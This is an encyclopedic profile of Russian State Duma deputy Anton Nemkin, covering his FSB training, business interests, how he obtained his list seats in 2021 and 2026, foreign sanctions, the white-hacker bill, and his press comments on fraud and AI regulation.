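# Anton Nemkin: career, State Duma seat and press commentary on digital policy

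## Who is Anton Nemkin, and what did he do before entering the State Duma?

Anton Nemkin is a Russian politician from United Russia, the party that backs President Vladimir Putin and dominates parliament. He trained at the academy of the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, and served in the FSB until 2014. He went into business, and in 2021 he became a deputy of the State Duma, the lower house. In his first term he sat on its Committee on Information Policy, Information Technologies and Communications (the IT committee), and journalists often quoted him on digital subjects, including artificial intelligence (AI). He has been first deputy chair of a new committee on digital development and AI since October 2026, according to *Госдума учредила комитет по цифровому развитию и ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian technology trade publication ComNews.

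### The State Duma and its committees

Russians elect the State Duma's 450 deputies for five-year terms, and each voter casts two votes. One is for a candidate in the voter's district, and the candidate with the most votes in each of the 225 districts wins a seat. The other is for a party. Parties that pass the 5 percent threshold divide the remaining 225 seats in proportion to their votes. Each party fills its seats from a federal list, which groups its candidates by region. Russian sources call each elected Duma a convocation. The eighth sat from 2021 to 2026, and voters chose the ninth in September 2026.

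A candidate who wins a list seat can decline it or give it up later, and it then goes to another candidate on the same party's list as a transferred mandate. To attract votes, parties head their lists with ministers, governors and other well-known people, knowing that many will keep their current jobs. In 2026, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov and Moscow mayor Sergei Sobyanin both won seats for United Russia and turned them down, according to Life.ru's list of the new deputies, *Депутаты Госдумы IX созыва 2026* (2026).

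The official result, which the Central Election Commission confirmed on 25 September 2026, produced the following chamber.

| Party | List seats | District seats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Russia | 140 | 209 | 349 |
| Communist Party | 32 | 5 | 37 |
| LDPR | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| New People | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| A Just Russia | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| Rodina | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Independents | 0 | 4 | 4 |

United Russia won 58 percent of the party vote but 78 percent of the seats. Most of that gap comes from the districts, where it took 93 percent of the seats, compared with 62 percent of the list seats. An ordinary law needs 226 votes in the Duma and a constitutional amendment needs 300, so the party can pass either alone. It could also do so in the eighth Duma, where it had won 324 seats. The other parties seldom oppose the Kremlin on large questions. A floor vote therefore rarely decides whether a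 bill the leadership wants will pass, and any bargaining over the details mostly happens earlier, in the government, the presidential administration and the committees.

Each bill goes to a lead committee, which reviews the draft, gathers opinions from the government and other committees, and recommends that the chamber adopt or reject the bill at first reading, a vote on the general idea. The committee has most influence after that, when deputies, senators, the government and the president can all propose amendments. It sorts these into two tables, one recommended for adoption and one for rejection, and at second reading the chamber usually votes on each table as a block. The bill's contents can change considerably at this stage. At third reading the deputies approve the finished text, which then goes to the upper house, the Federation Council, and on to the president for signature.

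The party factions divide the leading committee posts among themselves. *Избраны первые заместители и заместители председателей комитетов и комиссий Государственной Думы*, the State Duma's own account of the ninth Duma's election of deputy chairs on 13 October 2026, reports that the speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, told deputies that every faction, whatever its size, would now have a part in committee decisions. A committee can have several first deputy chairs; the labour committee received four, one of them a Communist. On the new digital committee, ComNews names only Nemkin in that post, under a chair from his own party, Aleksandr Sidyakin. Deputies told the outlet that the committee would deal with AI, online marketplaces and digital infrastructure. The older IT committee keeps communications and media regulation. The exact division of responsibilities between the two was still undecided in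 mid-October because the new committee's statute was only a draft.

### From the FSB Academy to business

Nemkin comes from Maykop, the capital of Adygea, a small republic in southern Russia. OpenSanctions, a database that combines governments' sanctions lists, gives the FSB Academy as his education. The academy, in Moscow, trains officers for the security service and goes back to the Higher School of the KGB, the Soviet security agency. Nemkin's specialty there was "Computers, complexes, systems, and networks", according to The Insider's *Theft, mistresses, and U.S. passports*, a 2026 investigation into members of the IT committee. (The accusations in the headline concern other deputies.)

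Despite the setting, this is an ordinary engineering subject. It appeared under the same name in the Russian state's list of degree courses, and civilian technical universities also taught it. Students learned how to design computers and link them into systems and networks. Nemkin therefore had formal technical training before journalists began treating him as an authority on digital policy. The degree doesn't show what he later did in the service, since a graduate with that specialty could have spent his career on interception or on running an office network.

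Nemkin served in the FSB until 2014. His rank, department, places of work and reasons for leaving are unclear. The Insider reports only that he worked in the security services after his studies. It also calls him a "security services officer" on the committee, in the present tense, but gives no evidence that he stayed in service after 2014, so "former officer" is the safer description.

It is unclear who employed Nemkin between 2014 and 2017, or whether he already owned companies by then. The gap matters more than it might in another career because it covers his move from state service into private business, when a former officer's contacts and knowledge are worth most to an employer or partner. He may simply have taken time to start something else, and as a private citizen in 2014 he had no duty to account for himself to the press.

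Nemkin was registered as an individual entrepreneur from 2017 to 2021. This is the simplest legal form for doing business in Russia. A person registers with the tax service, trades under his own name without setting up a company, and is liable for any debts with his own property. Freelance programmers, shopkeepers, landlords and consultants with large incomes all use it, so the status gives almost no indication of the size or nature of Nemkin's work. He could also have held shares in companies at the same time. He probably gave up the status because he entered the Duma in 2021, and Russian law bars sitting deputies from carrying on a business or taking paid work other than teaching, research or creative work.

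Nemkin also raced cars. He founded a team called Motor Sharks in 2017, drove in the Mitjet 2L series in 2017 and 2018, and joined the Russian Circuit Racing Series in 2019. On 28 May 2025, while a deputy, he became vice president of the Russian Automobile Federation.

His best-documented venture before politics is "Sochi Digital Valley", a fund he founded in 2018. The name suggests an effort to attract technology firms to Sochi, a resort city on the Black Sea, but the fund's purpose is otherwise unclear. The Russian word *fond* can mean either an investment fund or a non-profit foundation, and the short notices of the fund fit either meaning. Nemkin may therefore have managed other people's capital or headed a foundation that promoted the local technology industry.

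The only figure given for the fund, an estimated 250 million rubles of private investment, is also doubtful. That was about 4 million US dollars at 2018 exchange rates, which is modest for a technology fund but large for a local non-profit. The estimate might refer to money that backers had paid in, money they had promised, or money the founders hoped outside companies would spend on projects in Sochi. Until accounts or a list of investments become available, the figure is better evidence of what the founders wanted to do than of what the fund achieved. It is also unclear what became of the fund, whether it ever financed anything, and whether Nemkin kept a role in it after 2021.

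### Reported business interests

The claims about Nemkin's more recent business interests come from The Insider, an investigative outlet run from abroad by Russian journalists and banned in Russia as an "undesirable organisation". It reports that Nemkin and his closest relatives own IT companies that created, among other things, a Russian messenger called Serafim, and that Nemkin is linked to Vladex, a cryptocurrency exchange.

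These serious claims take up only two sentences of a long article. The passage names no company or relative, gives no dates or sizes of shareholdings, and quotes no reply from Nemkin. It does not separate his own holdings from his family's, and a "link" to an exchange could mean anything from founding it to knowing somebody who did. The article's introduction alleges more broadly that most members of the committee have undisclosed business interests and that some hope to sell the authorities their own replacements for foreign apps. Serafim would fit that description, but the passage on Nemkin does not say that he offered it to any ministry, or what he put in his official declarations. It also does not accuse him of breaking the law. Owning part of a company would not be illegal by itself, since the ban on deputies' business activity covers running a firm, not holding shares in one.

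Outsiders could in principle check the ownership claim. Russia keeps a state register of companies that names their founders and directors, and OpenSanctions publishes Nemkin's taxpayer number, which helps distinguish him from others with the same name. But Russian rules allow people under foreign sanctions to have their register entries closed to the public, and the US Treasury sanctioned Nemkin in March 2022, along with many other Duma members. Since 2023 the Duma has also released its members' income declarations only in summary form, without names. An empty search result would therefore prove little either way. The most useful facts would be the companies' founding dates, because a firm that Nemkin built as a private businessman before 2021 would be less concerning than one that his relatives set up while he was helping to write the rules for its market.

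Such interests matter because the Duma was legislating on messengers at the time. On 10 June 2025 it approved a bill to create a state messenger with built-in access to government services. dev.ua's *Russia plans to create a state messenger to replace WhatsApp and Telegram* reported that the Kremlin presented the project as a way to depend less on foreign platforms such as those two. A law of this kind benefits some companies, because technical requirements can decide which apps qualify and every restriction on a foreign service sends its users looking for a domestic one. A deputy on the responsible committee learns of such plans early and can propose amendments. If his family owns a messenger, the public has good reason to want to know about it when he argues for the restrictions.

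There is no public sign that Nemkin used his Duma seat to promote Serafim, his family's messenger. He publicly defended a competitor, Max, the app from the technology company VK that became the national messenger. In September 2025 he dismissed as "pure science fiction" the rumour that Max would use AI to report its users to the authorities, according to Meduza's *Russian lawmaker says new mandatory messenger app will not use AI* (2025). He told state media that the app had neither the technical means nor the legal grounds to do this, and that it worked like any other messenger. Someone trying to win the national contract for his family's product would be unlikely to defend its rival this way. He still has a conflict of interest, because a small Russian messenger could gain from the retreat of WhatsApp and Telegram, and a family with several IT companies could earn money from the same policy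 in other ways.

Vladex raises a similar problem in the cryptocurrency market. In 2024 the eighth Duma legalised cryptocurrency mining, the computing work that creates new coins, for registered companies and entrepreneurs. An exchange's value depends heavily on what such laws permit, so a deputy with a stake in one would have a direct financial interest in how he voted. The word "linked" leaves open whether Nemkin has a stake. There is a fair argument for letting people with his background sit on such a committee, since a parliament without members who have built software or run a technology business would regulate messengers and exchanges worse. That argument is much stronger when voters can see what those members own.

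## How did Nemkin get his State Duma seat, and did he keep it in 2026?

Nemkin entered the State Duma on 12 October 2021 with a party-list seat from Perm Krai, a region in the Urals, and he still has a seat after the September 2026 election. On 20 November 2026 the state news site Vesti, in *Россиянам рассказали, на чем основаны мошеннические схемы*, described him as a deputy and first deputy chair of the committee on digital development and AI. He was not among the United Russia candidates who won list seats outright in that election, so he either won a district or, more probably, took over a seat that another candidate declined.

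### How a list seat changes hands

The Central Election Commission distributes the list seats by adding up the votes of all parties above the threshold and dividing the total by 225, which gives the number of votes needed for one seat. In 2026 five parties passed the threshold with a combined 93.72 percent of the vote, so each seat required about 0.417 percent. United Russia's share, 58.21 percent according to Life.ru, was enough for 139.75 seats. The party first received 139. Three seats were left over after every party had received its whole number, and they went to the parties with the largest fractions, including United Russia, which brought its total to 140.

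The party's seats then go to individual candidates, starting with those in the national part of the list. United Russia had five such candidates in 2026, headed by Lavrov, which left 135 seats for its regional groups. The commission divides these using much the same calculation, based on the votes the party won in each group's territory. Within a group, candidates receive seats in the order the party ranked them. A candidate's chances therefore depend on his rank in the group and the party's result in that region, and very little on whether voters there know of him.

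Russians call the governors who head many of the regional groups "locomotives" because they pull the rest of the list behind them. When a governor declines a seat, it passes to the next candidate in the same group, according to *Кто из избранных по партийным спискам отказался от мандата депутата Госдумы* (2026) in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper. Vacant seats in the national part of the list also go to the regional groups.

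Deputies commonly enter the Duma this way. In 2026, 57 people turned down their seats, 48 of them heads of regions, according to the parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Хинштейн, Воробьев, Аксенов и Минниханов отказались от думских мандатов* (2026). Rossiyskaya Gazeta counts 47 United Russia governors. About two in five of United Russia's list seats thus went to someone other than the original winner.

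### The mandate from Perm Krai in 2021

Russians elected the eighth Duma on 17–19 September 2021. United Russia won 126 seats from its party list and 198 in the districts, according to the preliminary count in Interfax's *United Russia wins 324 Duma seats, Communists 57*. On 30 September the business newspaper Kommersant reported that Nemkin had received a seat from Perm Krai.

The date suggests that Nemkin received a transferred mandate, a seat that its original winner had declined. The commission had confirmed the election result on 24 September, and anyone who had won a seat outright would have been on its list then. Declined seats go to other candidates over the following days. In 2026 this took four days, from the confirmation of the result on 25 September to the transfers on 29 September.

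It is unclear who gave up the seat or what place Nemkin held in the Perm group. The head of the group most likely gave it up, since the leading candidate is often a governor with no plans to move to Moscow. But the seat could also have come from the national part of the list. Four of United Russia's five national candidates, including Lavrov and the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, declined their seats in 2021, and each refusal gave a regional group an extra seat.

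Nemkin's connection with Perm is just as uncertain. He comes from Maykop and had set up his technology fund in Sochi, both more than 1,500 kilometres from Perm. He may have had work or business partners in the region, but he did not need any, because Russian law lets a party put a candidate in any regional group, wherever the candidate lives. Party leaders can use this to bring people they want into the chamber. As the founder of a small technology fund with a background in the security service, Nemkin could have been useful to them on digital legislation.

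The political scientist Alexander Kynev (2022) describes a broader shift from reliance on electoral support to games within the elite in the subtitle of *Особенности социально-группового состава Госдумы-2021*, his study of who sat in the eighth Duma. Nemkin's nomination in Perm would fit that description, since he had no obvious following there to add to the party's vote. This is only an inference, because nobody has explained publicly who proposed him or why he ended up in that group.

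Nemkin held his seat "from Perm Krai" through the party's regional vote. Unlike a district deputy, who beats named opponents in a particular place and can lose to them next time, he depended mainly on the people who ranked the party's candidates for the following election to keep his seat.

### Foreign sanctions

Within months of taking office, Nemkin was under sanctions in several countries because of the Duma's part in the war against Ukraine. Australia listed him on 26 February 2022, two days after the full-scale invasion began, and the United Kingdom did so on 11 March. Britain listed him for voting for a law that ratified a treaty of friendship, according to the sanctions entry that the Latvian data company Lursoft reproduces in *Anton Igorevich NEMKIN*. It was one of two laws the Duma passed on 22 February 2022 to ratify treaties of friendship, cooperation and mutual assistance with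 the "people's republics" that Russian-backed separatists had proclaimed in Donetsk and Luhansk, in eastern Ukraine.

The United States sanctioned him on 24 March 2022, along with 327 other deputies and the Duma itself, because the deputies were Russian government officials. Canada has also sanctioned him, citing a grave breach of international peace and security. His EU listing probably dates from 23 February 2022, when the EU made its largest listing of deputies, covering the 351 who had voted on 15 February to ask Putin to recognise the two republics.

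The British, American and EU sanctions lists each added hundreds of deputies at once, either because they had cast the same vote or simply because they sat in the Duma. Nemkin's inclusion is therefore almost no indication of his own importance, and it is not evidence for the claims about his companies or his years in the FSB. The sanctions also did not affect his right to sit in the Duma or to stand again.

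### The 2026 election

United Russia announced its candidates for the ninth Duma at a congress on 28 June 2026. There were more than 600 across the list and the districts, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Москалькова, Савельева, Трутнев* (2026). Perm Krai had six candidates on the list and four in the districts, according to RBC's *Названы кандидаты на выборы в Госдуму IX созыва из Пермского края*. It is unclear whether Nemkin was one of these ten or ran elsewhere, and whether he took part in the party's primary. He must have stood somewhere, because only a candidate can win a district, and a vacant list seat can go only to a registered candidate on the same list.

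Nemkin is not among the 140 list winners the commission confirmed on 25 September. The Perm group appears to have won two seats outright, because Life.ru's copy of the results, which follows the order of the regional groups, lists the governor of Perm Krai, Dmitry Makhonin, directly before Andrei Klimov, a former senator for the region. Makhonin very probably declined his seat, since about as many governors gave up seats as had won them. That would have left at least one seat for the group's four remaining candidates.

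If Nemkin was among those four, the simplest explanation for his return is that he took over Makhonin's seat. But dozens of other groups had vacancies too, possibly including the one for Adygea, Nemkin's home region, whose head, Murat Kumpilov, had also won a list seat.

The commission transferred the declined seats on 29 September. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *ЦИК зарегистрировал депутатов Госдумы девятого созыва* (2026) names some of the recipients, including Alexander Zhukov, Pavel Krasheninnikov and the former chess champion Anatoly Karpov. Nemkin is not among those named, but the list covers only the best-known recipients and ends with "and others". Everyone on it had sat in the previous Duma. The party was clearly using transfers to bring back sitting deputies, which is the main reason to think Nemkin returned the same way.

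Nemkin may have won a district seat. United Russia won far more seats in the districts than it had to pass on through its list, and a deputy who enters from the list at one election can run in a district at the next. The commission's full list of district winners would show whether he won one. If he did not, its decisions of 29 September would show whose seat he received.

If Nemkin received a transferred mandate, he almost certainly got it on 29 September, the day of the transfers. Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported that Nikolai Bulaev, the commission's deputy chair, announced that day that the new Duma had no vacant seats. Vesti was calling Nemkin a deputy again by 8 October, in a headline about a telephone fraud, and the Duma elected its committees' deputy chairs on 13 October. The next known transfers, on 21 October, came too late and went to other people. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's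 *ЦИК передал два вакантных мандата депутатов Госдумы* (2026), the former head of Tuva, Sholban Kara-ool, took over a United Russia seat, and the former wrestler Arsen Fadzaev took over one from A Just Russia.

Some press mentions from this period are weak evidence that Nemkin kept his seat. The state broadcaster RT, in *Депутат Немкин: мошеннические сценарии становятся всё более персонализированными* (2026), called him a State Duma deputy on 21 September, the day after voting ended. He would still have been a deputy then even if he had lost, because the old Duma's powers last until the new one first meets. The reports from October and November do not have this problem, and his committee post is even stronger evidence, since only deputies can hold one.

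### After the election

Nemkin continued his public work with hardly a break. In the September interview with RT, he said that fraudsters were moving from invented prizes and bank problems to everyday situations. On 20 October he warned of messages that appear to come from government agencies and ask the recipient to call a given number. According to RT's *Немкин предупредил о новой схеме мошенников с сообщениями от госведомств* (2026), the trick is that the victim starts the conversation.

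In November he told RT that fraudsters vary their approach with the victim's age. They offer children free items or currency for online games, and can use a stolen game or messaging account to ask the parents for money. Older people are more likely to get a call about a new entry phone or a pension payment, followed by calls from supposed officials who insist that their savings are in danger. He advised ending any conversation in which someone urgently wants a code or a transfer, then checking the story independently. Vesti, which carried these remarks, also identified him as federal coordinator of United Russia's Digital Russia project, a party post he held alongside his new one in the Duma.

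## What did Nemkin do on the IT committee, and how did he become a frequent press commentator?

Nemkin was an ordinary member of the IT committee and is better known for his comments than for his bills. State news agencies quoted him under his committee title, mostly on fraud and less often on AI. Of his legislative causes, he has argued in most detail for legal protection for security researchers who look for flaws in software. The Duma rejected a bill to provide this in July 2025, and a replacement was still with the government in June 2026.

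### The IT committee and its successor

The IT committee handled bills on the media, the internet, telecommunications, personal data and the software industry. Alexander Khinshtein, a former journalist, became chair in January 2020, during the seventh Duma, and served until December 2024, when Putin made him acting governor of Kursk Region. Sergei Boyarsky, also from United Russia, succeeded him. Several deputies, including Anton Gorelkin, Marina Kim and Andrei Svintsov, held posts below the chair. Nemkin held no such post in June 2026, when the state news agency RIA Novosti described him simply as a member. A member can vote, propose amendments and sponsor bills, but the chair runs the committee and usually speaks for it.

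The ninth Duma split this work between two committees at its first sitting, on 30 September 2026. According to Vesti, the new committee under Sidyakin received AI, online marketplaces, digital platforms and unmanned systems such as drones. Boyarsky kept the older committee, and in October he told Vesti that it would still handle personal data protection, communications and the media. He expected some overlap because AI is spreading into every field, but thought AI was a large enough subject for its own committee.

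The new committee had nine members after Anton Tkachev joined on 17 November, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta. At least three of them, Nemkin, Kim and Tkachev, had served on the IT committee. Nemkin gained a senior post in the move, but Boyarsky's committee kept some of his usual subjects. It still handles telephone networks and leaked personal data, which phone fraud largely depends on.

Nemkin was already coordinating United Russia's Digital Russia project in June 2026, before the election. The party's projects are long-running campaigns, each on one theme, with coordinators in Moscow and the regions. This party job gives him no authority over legislation, but it is a reason for him to talk to the press about digital subjects, including those outside his committee's work.

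### The bill on "white hackers"

Russian deputies often sponsor bills in large groups, and a signature doesn't show whether a deputy drafted the text or only supported it. The number of bills Nemkin signed would therefore be a poor measure of his work. His part in the long effort to legalise "white hackers" is easier to follow because he has explained his reasons.

White hackers look for weaknesses in computer systems so that the owners can fix them before criminals find them. In Russia, individual researchers risk prosecution under the Criminal Code, which punishes unauthorised access to computers, while established security companies can do limited testing, according to Slashdot's *Russia Blocks Ethical Hacking Legislation Over Security Concerns*, a summary of a report in The Register. A researcher with the owner's written consent faces little risk. The problem is software whose owner has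 not agreed, or is a foreign company that no longer answers Russian customers.

The Ministry of Digital Development proposed changing the copyright rules in the Civil Code in 2022, and a first draft of the bill followed in 2023. It would have let lawful users of a program test it for flaws without the owner's permission, but they would have had to report any flaw to the owner within five working days. Nemkin was probably one of the bill's sponsors, although this is not confirmed. The Duma approved the bill in principle at first reading in October 2024.

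In July 2025 it rejected the bill. Deputies objected that researchers would have to tell companies in hostile countries about flaws in their products, and that those countries could then exploit the flaws. This is a reasonable worry, since many Russian organisations still use Western software and might not receive a repair in time. But a manufacturer that doesn't know about a flaw won't fix it, so the flaw remains in Russian systems, where someone else can find it.

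The deputies also raised a legal objection that was harder to answer. The bill did not explain how other Russian laws would accommodate white hackers, so a researcher could have followed the new copyright rule exactly and still been charged with unauthorised access.

Officials then prepared a much broader replacement. It would put all vulnerability research under a single system of state regulation, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Russia legalizes white hat hackers with new law* (2025), which relied on the Russian business outlet RBC. A week later, the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *In russia, Control over the Work of “White Hackers”* (2025) described the plan more harshly, reporting that researchers would have to identify themselves and appear in a register, companies would need state accreditation, and the FSB would supervise them. It also reported that anyone who failed to report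 a flaw could face criminal charges. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making the plan look bad, so these details need to be checked against the draft itself. If they are right, the replacement would make researchers' freedom to look for flaws depend on state permission.

Nemkin supported the effort in June 2026. He told RIA Novosti that the government had a revised package that took account of the industry's views, and that he hoped for balanced rules soon. He argued that an organisation's specialists often miss their own mistakes, and that white hackers act as independent auditors. He said they had found almost 14,000 vulnerabilities in the systems of Russian companies and state bodies in 2025, but gave no source for the figure. If it is accurate, much testing already takes place without the new law, presumably with the owners' consent.

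Nemkin said the rules are hard to write because white hackers use much the same tools and methods as criminals. The difference appears only at the last stage, when a white hacker reports the flaw and a criminal exploits it, and some people belong to both groups. He said this understandably worried law enforcement agencies and that legislators shared the concern. As a former FSB officer, he was well placed to understand it, but he still considered the benefits very large, including for critical infrastructure.

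On 26 November 2026 Vedomosti reported that the digital ministry had proposed an open platform where security specialists could look for flaws in Russian software. Limiting the platform to domestic products would avoid the objection about informing foreign companies, but it would do less for organisations that still depend on foreign programs.

### How his comments reached the press

The following comments, from September 2025 to November 2026, give an idea of what Nemkin talks about.

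| Date | Outlet | Subject | Type of comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | State media, quoted by Meduza | Rumour that the messenger Max would use AI to report users | Denial |
| 9 June 2026 | RIA Novosti and ПРАЙМ | A framework law on AI | Forecast |
| 9 June 2026 | RIA Novosti | Rules for white hackers | Progress report on planned legislation |
| 10 June 2026 | RIA Novosti | Children and neural networks | Advice and opinion |
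| 21 September 2026 | RT | More personal fraud scenarios | Warning |
| 8 October 2026 | Vesti | Telephone fraud | Warning |
| 20 October 2026 | RT | Fake messages from government agencies | Warning |
| 20 November 2026 | RT and Vesti | Fraud aimed at different age groups | Advice |

Half of these comments concern fraud. They offer practical, uncontroversial advice, such as ending a suspicious call, that someone outside parliament could also give. The outlet gets a short, useful story with an official's name on it, and the deputy gets publicity without having to defend a policy.

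All eight comments came through state media. The three from June appear to come from one interview with RIA Novosti, which the agency split into separate stories over two days. ПРАЙМ, a business news agency in the same state media group, then ran its own version of the remarks on AI legislation. One interview can therefore produce four or more news items, so a count of Nemkin's press mentions would exaggerate how often journalists sought him out.

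The only qualifications the June stories give for him are his committee seat and his role in Digital Russia. His training may help him explain technical subjects, but the stories do not mention his engineering degree or his years in the FSB.

The titles can also make a personal opinion look official. RIA Novosti reported his remarks under a headline that begins "In the State Duma" and continues with a call to protect children from the influence of neural networks. The Duma had made no such call, and the story quoted only Nemkin, who gave his own view in an interview. His interviews bind neither the committee nor the government. A committee takes a position by voting on a bill or adopting a formal opinion, and the government gives its own written opinions on bills.

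### His views on AI and the law that followed

Nemkin's main complaint in June 2026 was that Russian law had no proper terms or definitions for AI. According to ПРАЙМ's *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ могут рассмотреть до конца 2026 года* (2026), he said this made it difficult to fight abuse and to design support for developers. He acknowledged that some areas, such as recommendation algorithms, already had their own rules, but he wanted a comprehensive approach.

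He described two kinds of risk. The first was abuse, meaning fraud, hacking and deepfakes, which are fake recordings or images of real people. The second was open questions about education, copyright and who is responsible for what an AI system produces. The lack of definitions explains fraud less well than the other problems, because someone who clones a voice to steal money is committing fraud whether or not the law defines a neural network.

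The other risk Nemkin described concerned values. He said that Russian developers tried to take traditional values into account, but that products built on language models from abroad still made up much of the market. If one of these products were asked for a picture of a village house, he said, the result would probably look like an American farm. He argued that advertisers and the media then spread such images, and that these small details gradually shape how children see the world. He wanted to protect young people from outside influence, above all from "unfriendly states", the Russian government's term for countries that have imposed sanctions on it.

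The example is plausible, because an image model trained mainly on Western pictures will tend to produce Western houses when a request does not specify the country. The claim of a hostile influence on children is much harder to support, and Nemkin offered no evidence for it. The farmhouse could come from an uneven mix of training pictures without anyone intending to influence Russians.

He was more relaxed about children using AI. In the part of the interview that RIA Novosti published on 10 June, he said that a ban would probably not work, and that many children could teach adults to use these tools and were quicker than adults to recognise AI-made content. He favoured explanation and teaching, and did not want Russia to fall behind other countries. He said the rules should reflect that a neural network is a tool and that the main role always belongs to a human.

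Nemkin's forecast about legislation was correct but far too cautious about timing. In an interview on 9 June, he said he expected the Duma to begin considering a framework law before the end of the year. The Duma approved one at first reading on 7 July and passed it the next day. The Federation Council approved the law on 17 July, and Putin signed it on 26 July, according to Vesti.

On 6 July, the day before the first reading, even the committee's chair, Boyarsky, said only that the Duma might consider the bill before the session ended, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported. Nemkin's June forecast was a poor guide to the timetable. He may have known more than he could say, or the leadership may have decided to hurry after he spoke. Only one day separated the first reading from the final vote, so ordinary members had very little time to change the text. Three days after the vote, Vesti reported that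 deputies intended to do more work on the copyright question.

The law includes several things Nemkin wanted. It defines basic terms and creates two categories of Russian AI model, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta. "Sovereign" models may use only domestic components, while "national" models may include open foreign ones. Both must comply with Russian law and traditional spiritual and moral values. Developers of Russian models may train them on publicly available material without infringing copyright. The law also divides responsibilities for AI among the president, the government, federal agencies, state corporations and the central bank.

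This is weak evidence of Nemkin's influence. Traditional values had been official state policy since a 2022 presidential decree, and a member of United Russia would be expected to support them. The law also helps Russian developers more than it curbs the abuses he listed. Its values requirement covers the two Russian categories, so it would not by itself change what a foreign model draws when asked for a village house.

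### The argument over AI content labeling

Requiring labels on AI-generated material is one possible answer to deepfakes. Nemkin named deepfakes as a risk in a June interview but did not propose labels in the published parts. Other deputies did, and their dispute shows that one member's comment is weak evidence of where the Duma is heading.

Deputies rejected a mandatory "Made by AI" mark in June 2026 because they thought it would be hard to implement, the advertising trade site Sostav reported. The AI bill had also required labeling. Its final version only required platforms to give users the option, according to the business news site BFM.ru, whose experts doubted that this would solve the problem of deepfakes and fraud. The version Putin signed lets users label audio and video made with large AI models, RIA Novosti reported. Fraudsters who clone voices have good reason not to use the label.

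Deputies continued to argue about AI labels after the law passed. On 15 August Svintsov, a deputy chair of the IT committee, called mandatory labels pointless. In remarks carried by the radio station Govorit Moskva, he said everything would end up with a label because even an ordinary photo filter uses simple AI. He said work was under way on marking material made without AI instead. Two days later Nina Ostanina, a Communist, and three other deputies introduced a new bill to make labels compulsory for content that large AI models had created or altered, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta. Nemkin was not among its sponsors.

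Kim, then a first deputy chair of the IT committee, took up Svintsov's idea on 23 August, but as a guess about the future, whereas Svintsov had presented it as a plan in preparation. In comments that Vesti republished, she said she had a feeling that human-made work would soon need a mark, much like vegetables grown without pesticides. Both held higher posts than Nemkin on the committee, but their comments did not make clear whether it intended to do anything.

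### Criticism of the committee's internet restrictions

The committee's critics object most to its support for restricting foreign messengers and websites. The Insider calls the restrictions widely unpopular and describes the result as a "digital GULAG", citing measures against Telegram, YouTube and the gaming platform Roblox. It also reports that Boyarsky proposed treating critics of Max as "foreign agents", a legal status that brings heavy reporting duties and limits on public life. This would punish people for criticising a product, which goes well beyond regulating technology.

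The deputies present the restrictions as a defence of Russian sovereignty and traditional family values. Kim has said that children need protection from Roblox and has defended the ban on WhatsApp calls. Vyacheslav Petrov, another member, rejected the idea that Russia should stay on Western platforms and argue its case there. He compared this to playing cards against a cheat with a marked deck, because a platform's owner decides what its users see. The same is true of Max, where a Russian company close to the state has that power.

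Officials also cite fraud. When the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025, it said that criminals were using them to deceive people. In the autumn of 2026, Nemkin warned about fraud through text messages and online games as well as calls, which suggests that fraudsters adapted.

The Insider does not quote Nemkin defending the restrictions, but his comments about foreign AI models rest on the same idea, that foreign technology carries foreign influence and the state should shield young people from it. At least for AI, he preferred a milder remedy, teaching children rather than banning the tools.
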